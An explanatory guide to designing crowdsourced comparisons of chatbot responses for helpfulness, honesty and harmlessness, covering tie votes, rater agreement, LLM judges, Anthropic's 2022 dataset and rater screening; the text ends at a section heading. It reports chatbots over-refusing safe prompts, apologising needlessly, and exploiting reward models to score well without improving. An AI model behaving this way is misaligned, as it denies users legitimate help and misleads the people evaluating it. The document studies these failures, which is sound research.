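# Crowdsourced ratings of chatbot responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness: rater design, agreement and tie votes

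## What the ratings are and what they are used for

In crowdsourced ratings of chatbot responses, crowd workers vote on which of two responses to the same prompt is better, usually judging helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Crowd workers are paid by the task or the hour through an online platform. A rater is anyone who casts such votes, whether a crowd worker, an expert or a researcher. In each comparison, the rater sees one prompt with two responses, A and B.

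Researchers ask raters to compare answers because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good one. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert adds that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### One comparison, from prompt to result

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" Response A warns that bleach gives off poisonous gas when mixed with ammonia or acidic descaler, and tells anyone who has already mixed them to leave the room. Response B apologises, declines to discuss dangerous chemicals and suggests reading the label.

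Three raters see the pair. For each criterion they may vote for A, for B, or for neither. A vote for A or B is a decisive vote, and a vote that neither response is better on the criterion is a tie vote. The invented votes come out like this:

| Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | A | A | A | A |
| Which is more honest? | Tie | A | Tie | Tie |
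| Which is less harmful? | B | B | A | B |

The majority label is the answer that more than half of an item's raters gave. All three rows have one. If the harmlessness votes had been A, B and a tie, there would be no majority, and the researchers would need a rule for whether to discard the item, ask another rater or record a tie. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how groups of raters differ, records a tie when a group splits.

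Rater 3's vote on harmlessness was not necessarily careless. Raters 1 and 2 may have worried that somebody could misuse the list in response A, while Rater 3 may have worried that somebody who got no warning would mix the bottles. The majority label is B, and it doesn't record either reason.

One label is weak evidence about two chatbots, so the researchers repeat the exercise over, say, 100 prompts, with System X and System Y each answering every one. They then identify which system wrote A and which wrote B for each prompt, and count the majority labels. On helpfulness, suppose X wins 48, Y wins 32, and 20 are ties. The same votes give X a win rate of 60% if the researchers leave the ties out (48 of 80), 58% if they count each tie as half a win, and 48% if they divide X's wins by all 100 comparisons.

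### Helpful, honest and harmless

The three criteria come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. People in the field usually shorten them to HHH.

- A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do what the user asks, so long as that is not harmful. It is concise, asks for details it needs, and redirects a request that rests on a misunderstanding.
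- An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses as much confidence as it has grounds for. This covers information about itself, including what it can and cannot do.
- A harmless assistant does not offend or discriminate, and it declines to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, puts the same ideas more briefly. It says the model should help users solve their task, not fabricate or mislead, and not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment.

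These definitions leave much to the rater's judgment. Askell and colleagues themselves called the criteria "subtle and ambiguous", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which ranks HHH among the most influential frameworks of its kind, also describes the three qualities as loosely defined. What counts as harmful, in particular, varies with the person judging and the setting.

The criteria can also conflict. In the cleaning example, the refusal is rated better on harmlessness and worse on helpfulness, and neither label is a mistake. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe this conflict in models they trained at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some of their earlier models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their explanation was that a flat refusal is easy to learn and enough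 to score very well on harmlessness, whereas being helpful takes more skill. They also found that a model trained to predict votes on one criterion did much worse than chance at predicting votes on the other.

A rater who is asked only which response is "better" must decide alone how to resolve that conflict, and two careful raters may decide differently. This is why the table above has a separate question for each criterion.

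### Three uses for the same votes

Developers can use the votes to train a chatbot. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons and used them to train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which response their raters would prefer. They then adjusted the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that the reward model scored its responses higher.

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score s. The gap between two scores converts into a predicted probability that a rater will prefer A:

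P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is about 73%. A vote for A widens the gap between the scores, and a vote for B narrows it. The scores are only relative. Lambert points out that the winning response is often incorrect and only better than the alternative on the screen.

Researchers also use the votes to compare finished systems by win rate. Ouyang and colleagues counted how often raters preferred each model's responses to those of a fixed baseline model, on prompts from users whose data was not used in training. Raters can see the same screen whether their votes are for training or evaluation. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare two models and can vote for a tie.

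The remaining, newer use of the ratings is to test LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model that, like a human rater, receives the prompt, the responses and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict. In the standard procedure, described in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), several people rate each item and the researchers merge those ratings into one "gold label". The judge's score is the share of items on which its verdict matches that label.

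In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to give safe, useful answers to sensitive prompts of the kind that chatbots tend to refuse. An LLM judge compared the new responses with the old ones, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and could declare a tie. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated a small sample of the same comparisons, and the researchers checked the judge against the workers' majority labels.

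### Why a wrong label costs more in some uses than in others

If System X gives a better response than System Y in 60% of comparisons, with no ties, and one label in five is wrong at random, X's measured win rate will be about 56%. X keeps 80% of its real wins (48 percentage points) and is wrongly credited with 20% of Y's (8 points). The lead shrinks, but X is still ahead, because errors in one direction partly cancel errors in the other.

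When labels of the same quality are used to check an LLM judge that is right 90% of the time, the judge appears to be right only 74% of the time, if its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. It matches the label when both are right (72%) or both are wrong (2%). Of the 26 mismatches in every 100 comparisons, 18 are the raters' errors. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) checked LLM judges against crowd workers from the recruitment platform Prolific. Similarly, when the researchers read through the disagreements, they tended to side with the judge. That is their own opinion, but they had already cautioned that crowd workers "are not a source of ground truth".

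Researchers can sometimes correct for this. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for when the raters' error rates are known and the judge errs independently of them. In the toy example, the correction is (0.74 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), which recovers the true 90%. Both conditions are hard to meet. The errors are not independent if the same confident tone misleads both the judge and a crowd worker, as may well happen.

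Training is the harder case to assess. For the pair that scored 2 and 1, a correct vote for A pushes the scores apart in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to B winning. A mistaken vote for B pushes them together in proportion to 0.73, so one wrong label offsets nearly three right ones. If the comparison has only one vote and it is wrong, no other votes on that item can offset it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise such errors, and that the chatbot being trained can then find responses that score well without being any better.

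This worry has a limit, because a reward model learns from thousands of votes and scattered errors partly cancel out there too. In an experiment described in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), performance declined gradually as the share of deliberately randomised training labels rose. But real errors are not random. *CleanRM* (2026) stresses that the chance of a wrong label differs substantially from one comparison to the next. Errors that cluster on one kind of prompt are probably more dangerous, since a reward model cannot distinguish them from a real preference.

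Averaging many ratings does not remove a bias that most raters share. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the individual rater, and noise that varies between sessions. A large study averages out the noise, and also the individual habits if they differ from rater to rater. But if most raters favour longer answers, more votes will only measure that preference more precisely. A stable ranking also does not prove that the labels behind it are sound. *Whose Gold?* found that groups of raters differ widely on single items, and that a leaderboard with few models can hide the difference.

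### Crowd workers, experts and LLM judges

Crowd workers now share this work with other kinds of rater. Lambert wrote in 2026 that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that many newer teams use feedback from AI systems instead of human data. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook, he notes that machine-made data is cheaper and much faster to collect, which is its main attraction.

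Neither experts nor LLM judges provide perfect labels. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts, crowd workers and language models on the same conversations. The three experts mostly agreed, but they had enough reasonable disagreements that the researchers advised against treating expert labels as ground truth. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, found that LLM judges tended to overlook missing information and subtle factual errors that human raters penalised heavily. It suggests having LLM judges do most of the ranking and people check the most important or risky decisions.

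### Three questions to put to any study

*What were the raters asked?* A headline that people "preferred" System X could be based on a question about helpfulness, about harm, or about which response was simply better. In the cleaning example, the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. The definition of each criterion matters too. Bai and colleagues largely let their crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, while Manoranjan and colleagues defined the more helpful response as the one that better met the user's underlying need for information.

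A majority label looks the same whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. Studies therefore report how often raters gave the same answer, often with a statistic such as kappa that corrects for chance agreement. Low agreement does not by itself show that the raters did poor work. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), in which experts compared long research answers, found that agreement fell when the systems were close in quality and rose substantially when the researchers kept only three clearly different systems.

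Researchers may drop tie votes, split them between the two systems, or never offer the option. In the toy example, changing only how ties were counted moved the win rate from 48% to 60%. Ties can also distort the check of an LLM judge against human raters. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), Prolific workers answered "About the same" far more often than the LLM judges called a tie, which accounted for much of the gap between their verdicts. Raters also don't explain their tie votes. Rater 1 may have chosen a tie on honesty because both responses about cleaning products were equally truthful, or because Rater 1 knows no chemistry and could not tell.

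## Writing the question and the answer options

The designer of a rating task decides whether to ask one overall question or one per criterion, whether to define the criteria, and whether to show responses singly or in pairs. The designer also decides which answers to offer, and later analysis cannot recover an answer that raters had no way to give.

### One overall question or one per criterion

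A question about overall quality is quick to answer, but each rater has to decide what standard to apply. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to get the smell out of gym shoes. One response is two sentences long and the other lists seven steps, so the vote depends on whether the rater prefers a short answer or one with more ideas.

Raters can agree about every criterion and still prefer different responses. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a visitor asking how to get to a campus. Response A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Response B recommends one option in a dozen words or fewer. Each response meets a different two of the four criteria. If A's two criteria carry weights of 0.35 each and B's carry 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same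 margin. An overall vote therefore depends on how the rater weighted the criteria, which nobody recorded.

Asking separate questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness keeps the judgments apart, but it takes longer and may not produce an overall winner. Researchers who need a winner can state the rule for choosing one in advance, for example that a serious risk of injury outweighs any amount of extra help. Researchers who want to know how raters themselves would weigh the three qualities should also ask which response is better overall.

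### A written rubric or the rater's own opinion

Whether to give raters a strict rubric or ask which response they prefer depends on whether two careful raters ought to give the same answer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how people's preferences differ. For their Community Alignment dataset, they asked people in five countries to choose their preferred response from four. The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. A strict rubric would have defeated the purpose, because differences between people would have counted as mistakes.

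*HELM Instruct*, by contrast, attached a worded description to every score and gave the human raters guidelines and graded examples. This makes the ratings more comparable, but they then measure how well responses meet the researchers' standard, which may not be what users want.

A study mixes the two approaches if it asks raters "Which is more harmful?" without defining harm, then treats the majority label as the correct answer and marks an LLM judge wrong for disagreeing with it. This is a problem because it treats the raters' opinions as facts.

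A study of opinions also needs responses that differ in ways people care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 models and found that a set of four responses sampled in the usual way contained one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average. A grieving person who wants a reply that speaks to their faith will often not find one among the options. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

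### Comparing two responses or scoring each alone

Crowd workers for *HELM Instruct* saw one response at a time and scored it from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The researchers argue for this design on the grounds that comparing responses does not measure their absolute quality. When they wrote, GPT-4 had a rating of 1162 on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), which placed it above weaker models but did not show whether it made things up 1% or 50% of the time.

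The usual argument for comparisons is that they are easier to make consistently. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), annotators gave the same answer 57.3% of the time when they compared two responses and 44.2% of the time when they scored one. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison offered three answers and the scale offered five, so raters picking at random would have agreed about 33% and 20% of the time. Agreement was about 24 points above that crude benchmark in both formats.

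The two formats can also produce different winners. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores for single responses with scores for two responses side by side. The results were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers attributed this to annotators focusing on different qualities in each format. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a similar effect in LLM judges, where comparing two responses magnifies small differences in tone or style, while scoring them separately can miss subtle differences. Crowd workers may not behave the same way, but the risk is plausible enough to test in a pilot.

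Researchers can later turn separate scores into comparisons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diverging Preferences* with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters scored each response from 1 to 5. They counted a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. Two equal scores then look like a tie, although a rater who gave both responses a 4 may still have liked one better.

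Comparisons are better for ranking systems that are close in quality. If the question is whether a system is good enough to use, raters have to judge its responses against a standard.

### Forced choice, ties and degrees of preference

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) sorts answer formats by whether people rate or rank the options, whether they may express indifference, and whether they say how far apart the options are. For chatbot responses, the common formats are these:

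| Format | Answers offered | What the researcher cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | Whether the rater saw any difference |
| Choice with a tie | A, B or tie | How large the difference was, or why the rater chose a tie |
| Graded preference | A or B, slightly or much better, often with a tie | Whether either response was any good |
| Separate scores | A number for each response | Preferences smaller than one step on the scale |

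Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B. Thirty prefer A, ten prefer B, and sixty see no difference. With a tie option, A leads by three to one among the votes that aren't ties. Under forced choice, the sixty must also pick a response. If they split evenly, A's lead shrinks to 60–40. If 40 of them choose B because it is longer, the result is 50–50.

Forced choice stops raters from clicking "tie" to save effort, and it can pick up slight preferences that they would otherwise not report. But it also prevents them from reporting real ties, which are common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with many votes on Chatbot Arena.

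A tie option needs careful wording too. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual models, gave raters a button marked "Both are equal" but told them to use it only if necessary, when both responses were garbage or when they were unable to analyse them. If both responses were good, raters had to pick the better one, so ties in this study are not a sign that two systems were equally good.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives raters a separate option for bad pairs, "Neither response is valid". The researchers discarded any item if even one rater chose this option. For the remaining items, they averaged the three preference scores that agreed most closely and rounded the result. This can create a tie that nobody voted for. If one rater slightly prefers A (−1) and two slightly prefer B (+1 each), the average is 0.33, which rounds to zero.

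### How Anthropic asked the question in 2022

Bai and colleagues made all of these choices in the collection that became Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 1,000 citations of the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it.

Anthropic picked its regular crowd workers mainly for the quality of their conversations. A worker typed a message to a chatbot, saw two responses and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The workers did one of two tasks:

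- In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or help with a piece of work and chose the more helpful and honest response.
- In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

The first round of collection yielded about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

"More helpful and honest" combines two questions. A worker comparing a thorough response that contained a doubtful claim with a thin but accurate one could not record separate judgments of helpfulness and honesty. The instructions said that "lying isn't helpful", which in effect treats honesty as part of helpfulness, but Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking.

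The researchers deliberately let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller set they had checked more intensively.

Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues kept only the comparisons with a preference stronger than the weakest level, and gave them equal weight. The dataset contains no ties because of this filter, so their absence doesn't show how often workers saw little or no difference between the responses.

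The researchers came to regret asking workers to choose the more harmful response in red-teaming conversations. They had done so to let workers explore the chatbot's weaknesses fully. Because each conversation continued from the chosen response, it tended to get worse with every turn. Beyond the first turn, the data therefore contained examples of what the models should avoid, but none of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request.

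Bai and colleagues had wanted a model, which they called a "hostage negotiator", that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They advised other researchers to have workers choose the more beneficial response instead.

In early versions of the experiment, some workers found it confusing to choose the least harmful response while they were trying to provoke harm, and this often led to errors in the data. A simple solution would be to have one person write the attack and another, who has no stake in its success, judge the responses.

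### What "harmless" turned out to mean

When a worker marks one response as more harmful, the other becomes the "harmless" one in the dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues checked these supposedly harmless responses by sorting a random tenth of the 42,000 preferred conversations by hand.

| Category | What the chatbot did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful | 11.8% |
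| Unhelpful | Produced nonsense, misunderstood, repeated the question or asked for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about minorities | 43.7% |

The exact shares are open to question. The paper's authors sorted the conversations themselves, and only one of them labelled each conversation. Some workers also asked innocent questions, such as whether time only flows forward, and the categories have no obvious place for ordinary answers to these. Still, only a very large error would overturn the main result that most of the "harmless" conversations were not examples of good behaviour.

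A worker can vote correctly and still cause a harmful response to be labelled harmless. Suppose a user asks for an insulting message to send to a colleague. Response A contains one insult and response B contains a page of slurs. A worker who marks B as more harmful is right, but A then goes into the dataset as the harmless response. No vote could have produced a better label, because both responses were harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice". Similarly, a worker is right to mark a string of meaningless symbols as less harmful than a slur.

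How much this matters depends on how developers use the votes. Training a reward model on the vote only teaches it to score A higher than B, which is correct, but training a chatbot to imitate the preferred responses trains it to copy the insult.

In their own experiment, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models to imitate the preferred responses, and then trained them on the comparisons. A version of GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 61% of unsafe prompts, against less than 1% for a version trained only on the helpfulness data. But it also refused 34% of safe prompts, against 0.1%. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, some of which apologised for not understanding the question. The researchers thought this was probably because so many of the preferred responses failed in the same way.

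Asking raters to compare responses can establish which one is less harmful, but the researcher has to ask about each response on its own to find out whether it is harmless.

### MultiPref: separate votes and an overall vote

Raters had more to do for MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as having a graduate degree in the relevant field. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), each rater judged helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference independently. They could call a tie, or say that one response was slightly or significantly better.

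In the cleaning example, a MultiPref rater could have rated the warning more helpful, the refusal less harmful, the two equally truthful, and the warning better overall. In Anthropic's 2022 format, the rater would have made only a single choice.

Pan and colleagues used MultiPref to test how well the three criterion votes predict the overall vote. Their strict rule predicts an overall vote for A if at least one criterion favours A and none favours B, and vice versa. It makes no prediction if the criteria conflict or all three are tied.

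They applied this rule to 80 raters who had judged enough comparisons. These raters had cast 3,515 decisive overall votes in the test data. The rule made a prediction for 3,269 of these votes, or 93%, and only 23 of the predictions were wrong. It could not predict the other 246. In another 100 cases, the criteria pointed to a winner but the rater called the pair a tie overall.

Raters may have produced this close fit by weighing the criteria and then reaching an overall view, or by picking a favourite first and then marking it up on every criterion. In the second case, the separate votes add little information. The votes alone cannot show which happened, but a researcher could investigate by asking half the raters the overall question first and the other half last.

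Criterion votes predicted other raters' overall votes far less accurately than the rater's own. Pan and colleagues repeated the test, replacing each rater's criterion votes with the average of the other three raters' votes. On the 2,707 decisive overall votes for which both versions made a prediction, the share of wrong predictions rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. Using a single other rater instead of an average gave a similar result. So a study that asks one group about helpfulness and harm and another for an overall preference should not assume that the first group's answers explain the second's.

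Conflicts between criteria caused further disagreement. In a separate sample of 700 comparisons, Pan and colleagues found 73 on which all four raters agreed about which response, if either, was better on each criterion. The criteria conflicted in 23 of these, and in seven of the 23 some raters preferred A overall while others preferred B. This happened in none of the other 50. The numbers are small, but they fit the point of the campus example, that people who agree about the strengths of each response can still weigh them differently.

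### Why honesty is the hardest criterion

A rater can often judge helpfulness from the prompt and the responses alone, but judging honesty requires other information. Most crowd workers have no time to check whether a response is true and no way to tell whether the model has good grounds for its confidence.

Designers often narrow the honesty criterion or leave it out. MultiPref's raters voted on truthfulness, which doesn't cover confidence, and the five criteria in *HELM Instruct* don't include honesty.

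Raters who do not check facts can only judge whether a response seems honest. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, even though these are about the easiest falsehoods to detect, since checking one takes a single click.

In one example of what a model can learn from such votes, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the chatbot admits that it doesn't know and suggests a search. The other response is a fluent explanation attributed to a government website, but it puts the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538 and the number needed to win at 250 instead of 270. Anthropic's reward models scored the second response much higher.

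That example is limited evidence because Anthropic researchers wrote the misleading response by hand, so it differed from the model-written text the reward models had learned from. Large models trained on the workers' votes did better on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, but Bai and colleagues said they did not expect this kind of training to be the best approach to honesty.

Asking a separate question about accuracy does not guarantee that raters will judge it separately from overall quality. *Diverging Preferences* cites earlier work in which raters' scores for a response's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their own scores for its overall quality. Raters may base their quality scores on correctness, but they may also assume that a response they like is correct, and the paper notes that errors can be difficult to detect.

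An invented example shows how a "cannot tell" option can affect ratings. In each of 100 comparisons, only one response contains a false statement. Raters spot the error in 30 comparisons. In the other 70 they judge by tone, and the false response sounds more confident in 42 of those.

| | Vote for the accurate response | Vote for the false response | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 58 | 42 | – |
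| With "cannot tell" | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The second row has fewer usable votes, but all of them are right. The researcher can also see from it that raters were unable to judge most of the material, which the first row does not show. The example assumes that raters recognize when they don't know the answer. In practice, some will be sure of a wrong answer, and the option will not prevent those errors.

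If the budget allows, researchers have better remedies. They can give raters a reference answer, pay them for the time it takes to look things up, or ask them to copy out the statement that decided their vote so that it can be checked later. If none of this is practical, researchers should ask which response *seems* more accurate and report the result in those words.

### A model question set

The questions below are for a study that compares two systems on all three criteria. They are a starting point, and their exact wording should be tested in a pilot. Raters should see the questions with the systems' names hidden and with A and B in random order.

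1. **Helpfulness.** "Which response does more to give this user what they need? Ignore possible harm, which question 3 covers. A longer response is not better unless the extra material is useful."
2. **Accuracy.** "Which response has fewer or less serious false statements? Count guesses that it presents as facts. You may look things up. Copy the statement that decided your vote and say how you checked it."
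3. **Harm.** "Suppose people who might plausibly send this message acted on the response. Which response would lead to less harm? Count harm from a missing warning as well as harm from dangerous information."
4. **Overall.** "Taking everything into account, which response would you rather this user received? Give your own opinion."

The third question makes clear whether a missing warning counts as a harm, a point that may have divided the raters in the cleaning example. The fourth is explicitly a request for an opinion. A study with a fixed rule for trading help against harm should state that rule in the fourth question instead.

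Every question has the same five answers:

| Answer | When to choose it | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | A has an advantage that matters on this question, even if both are good or both are bad | Decisive vote |
| B is better | B has such an advantage | Decisive vote |
| Both good | Both meet the standard, with no difference that matters | Tie vote |
| Both bad | Both fall short, with no difference that matters | Tie vote |
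| Cannot tell | You lack the knowledge or the time to judge | Separately, not as a tie |

For the harm question, "both good" should read "both harmless" and "both bad" should read "both harmful".

These options alone would not have prevented the problem in Anthropic's data. If response A contains one insult and response B contains a page of slurs, a rater will correctly answer that A is better, and developers will again be unable to tell from the vote that both are harmful. Anyone who votes for A or B should therefore also be asked, "Is the response you chose acceptable as it stands?" Raters can answer yes, no or cannot tell. If a rater answers no, the comparison can still be used to rank the two systems, and developers will know not to use the winning response as an example for a chatbot to imitate.

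Four questions with follow-ups take much longer than one, and tired raters may start to give the same answer to all of them. Researchers who only need to know which system is more helpful should ask only the first question and its follow-up. In a pilot, researchers can ask raters to explain each vote in a sentence. If raters explain a vote on harm by saying that the response was too short, the wording of the question needs more work.

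## Finding, screening and paying raters

For two decades, researchers could find crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and most of the Anthropic data described above came from there. The site has now closed, but readers of the older studies need to know how it chose and paid raters.

### How Mechanical Turk worked

Amazon launched the site in 2005. Employers, called requesters, posted small tasks with a price on each, and workers picked the ones they wanted. The requester then approved the work and paid for it, or rejected it and paid nothing. The lowest allowed price was one cent, however long the task took. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, describe the main filters that requesters could apply:

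- **Approval rate.** This is the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters approved. Researchers often demanded 98% or 99%. Two rejections bring a worker with 100 tasks down to 98%, but leave a worker with 5,000 tasks at 99.96%, so a strict threshold mainly shuts out newcomers.
- **Masters status.** Amazon gave this to workers with a good record across many kinds of task. Workers reported that nobody had received it since 2019, in which case a "Masters only" study excluded everyone who joined later.
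- **Location.** Requesters used a worker's country as a rough guide to language and cultural knowledge.
- **Custom qualifications.** A requester could give individual workers a score, for example on a test, and admit only those above a threshold.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026. According to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), the site closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Researchers can no longer repeat Mechanical Turk studies, including the 2026 SHARD ratings, with the same pool of workers.

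The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that now recruit people to train models. Prolific specialises in research participants, while managed vendors sell access to workers they have selected. Researchers can also hire individual freelancers through a marketplace such as Upwork.

Most of the older screening criteria still apply, apart from Masters status. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) used 428 Prolific workers to compare pairs of chatbot-generated interfaces, with the option to vote for a tie. All were native English speakers in the United States with a degree, more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 90%. They earned $16 an hour, and three of them judged each pair. A researcher who buys ratings from a vendor should ask for the same details, because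 the vendor's selection rules are part of the study's method.

### Anthropic's twenty workers

Bai and colleagues invited US Mechanical Turk workers with Masters status to talk to Anthropic's models. They had also tried the platform's general and international workforce and thought the data considerably worse, though they based this on spot checks. They then reviewed the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied.

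Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not select workers by how often their votes agreed with anyone else's. When they later compared votes on about 320 examples, workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They called the agreement poor, although they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

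Anthropic also hired workers on Upwork and paid them by the hour, which made it easier to encourage careful conversations. Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total.

The "wisdom of the crowd" that Bai and colleagues hoped for depends on independent errors. Votes by the same person are not independent, because everyone has habits, such as a liking for long answers. A standard formula shows the cost:

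effective votes = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of votes, m is the number each worker casts, and r is the correlation between two votes by the same worker. If r is only 0.05, 1,000 votes carry as much information as 290 independent ones when 20 workers cast 50 each, and as much as 833 when 200 workers cast five each.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in real ratings. They simulated comparisons between a model that imitated human raters perfectly and one with some of its answers scrambled. In one dataset, the same people had rated social media comments in batches of 20. Establishing that the first model was more accurate took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored these batches and 2,500 when it took them into account.

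Anthropic's data therefore came largely from a small group of regular workers. They may have been good judges, and the researchers encouraged them to vary their subjects. But this did not make the group itself more diverse, and the selection favoured people whose writing Anthropic's researchers admired. Developers have trained many models on the dataset, so the tastes of about 20 people may have had a wide influence. Any study should report how many workers took part and what share of the votes the busiest ones cast.

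### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | People who cannot apply the instructions | People who take care only during the test |
| Practice items with feedback | Misunderstandings of the question | Carelessness later on |
| Attention checks | Clicking without reading | Language models, and workers who recognise the check |
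| Repeated items | Random votes | Consistent habits, such as always choosing the longer response |
| Time limits | Impossibly fast work | Workers who leave the page open and do something else |
| Hidden model identity | Loyalty to a brand | A response that gives away its source |
| Random left-right order | A systematic advantage for one side | The random error that side-clickers still add |
| Cap per worker | One person's taste dominating the result | Tastes that most workers share, and people with several accounts |

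Researchers can combine several safeguards cheaply. *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a machine's advice was more helpful than the top-rated human reply on Reddit. Workers had to pass an exam, received feedback on their work and did not know which reply came from the machine. Three workers judged each pair, for $1.86 in total. At the study's minimum pay of $15 an hour, that covers at most two and a half minutes per worker.

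If a study is meant to collect raters' own opinions about harm, practice feedback that marks one opinion as wrong will teach raters to repeat the researcher's opinion. Feedback is safer on practice items with an undisputed answer, such as a response that ignores the question.

Randomizing the order of the two responses matters even if most raters are careful. Suppose 80% of votes reflect a real preference, split evenly between System X and System Y, and the other 20% go to whichever response is on the left. If X is always on the left, it wins 60% of the votes. Random order brings this back to 50%, but the votes based on position still make real differences look smaller. If 70% of the real preferences were for X, X would win only 66% of all votes.

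**Repeated items** work best with the two responses swapped, because a rater who picks the left response both times has contradicted themselves. A rater who chooses randomly between A and B has about a 3% chance of answering all five of five repeated pairs consistently. The responses in each pair should differ clearly, since a careful rater may change their mind about a close pair.

Traditional attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", have become less useful because language models pass them easily. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried open-ended questions instead in a survey about drones and privacy. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people suspected of using a language model named a scientist, but only one other participant did. An ordinary comprehension question still helped, as suspected users got it right 67%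 of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else. Xu and Malkin think some of the suspected users had a chatbot write their answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly, which is worrying for a rating task made up mostly of clicks.

Time limits are less effective than they seem. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of workers said that when a task had a minimum time, they did other things until it had passed. A maximum time can penalize conscientious workers, and one described running out of time after a great deal of careful effort. Researchers should automatically exclude raters only for finishing faster than anyone could read the responses.

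A **cap** on votes per person keeps a few people from casting most of the votes. With a limit of 20 votes each, 1,000 votes require at least 50 people. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated studies of machine translation. They recommend giving every rater an equal share of the work and having the same rater judge every system's output for a given input, so that a harsh rater is harsh on all the systems alike. A cap slows collection because the fastest workers have to stop when they reach it.

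### When screening removes a point of view

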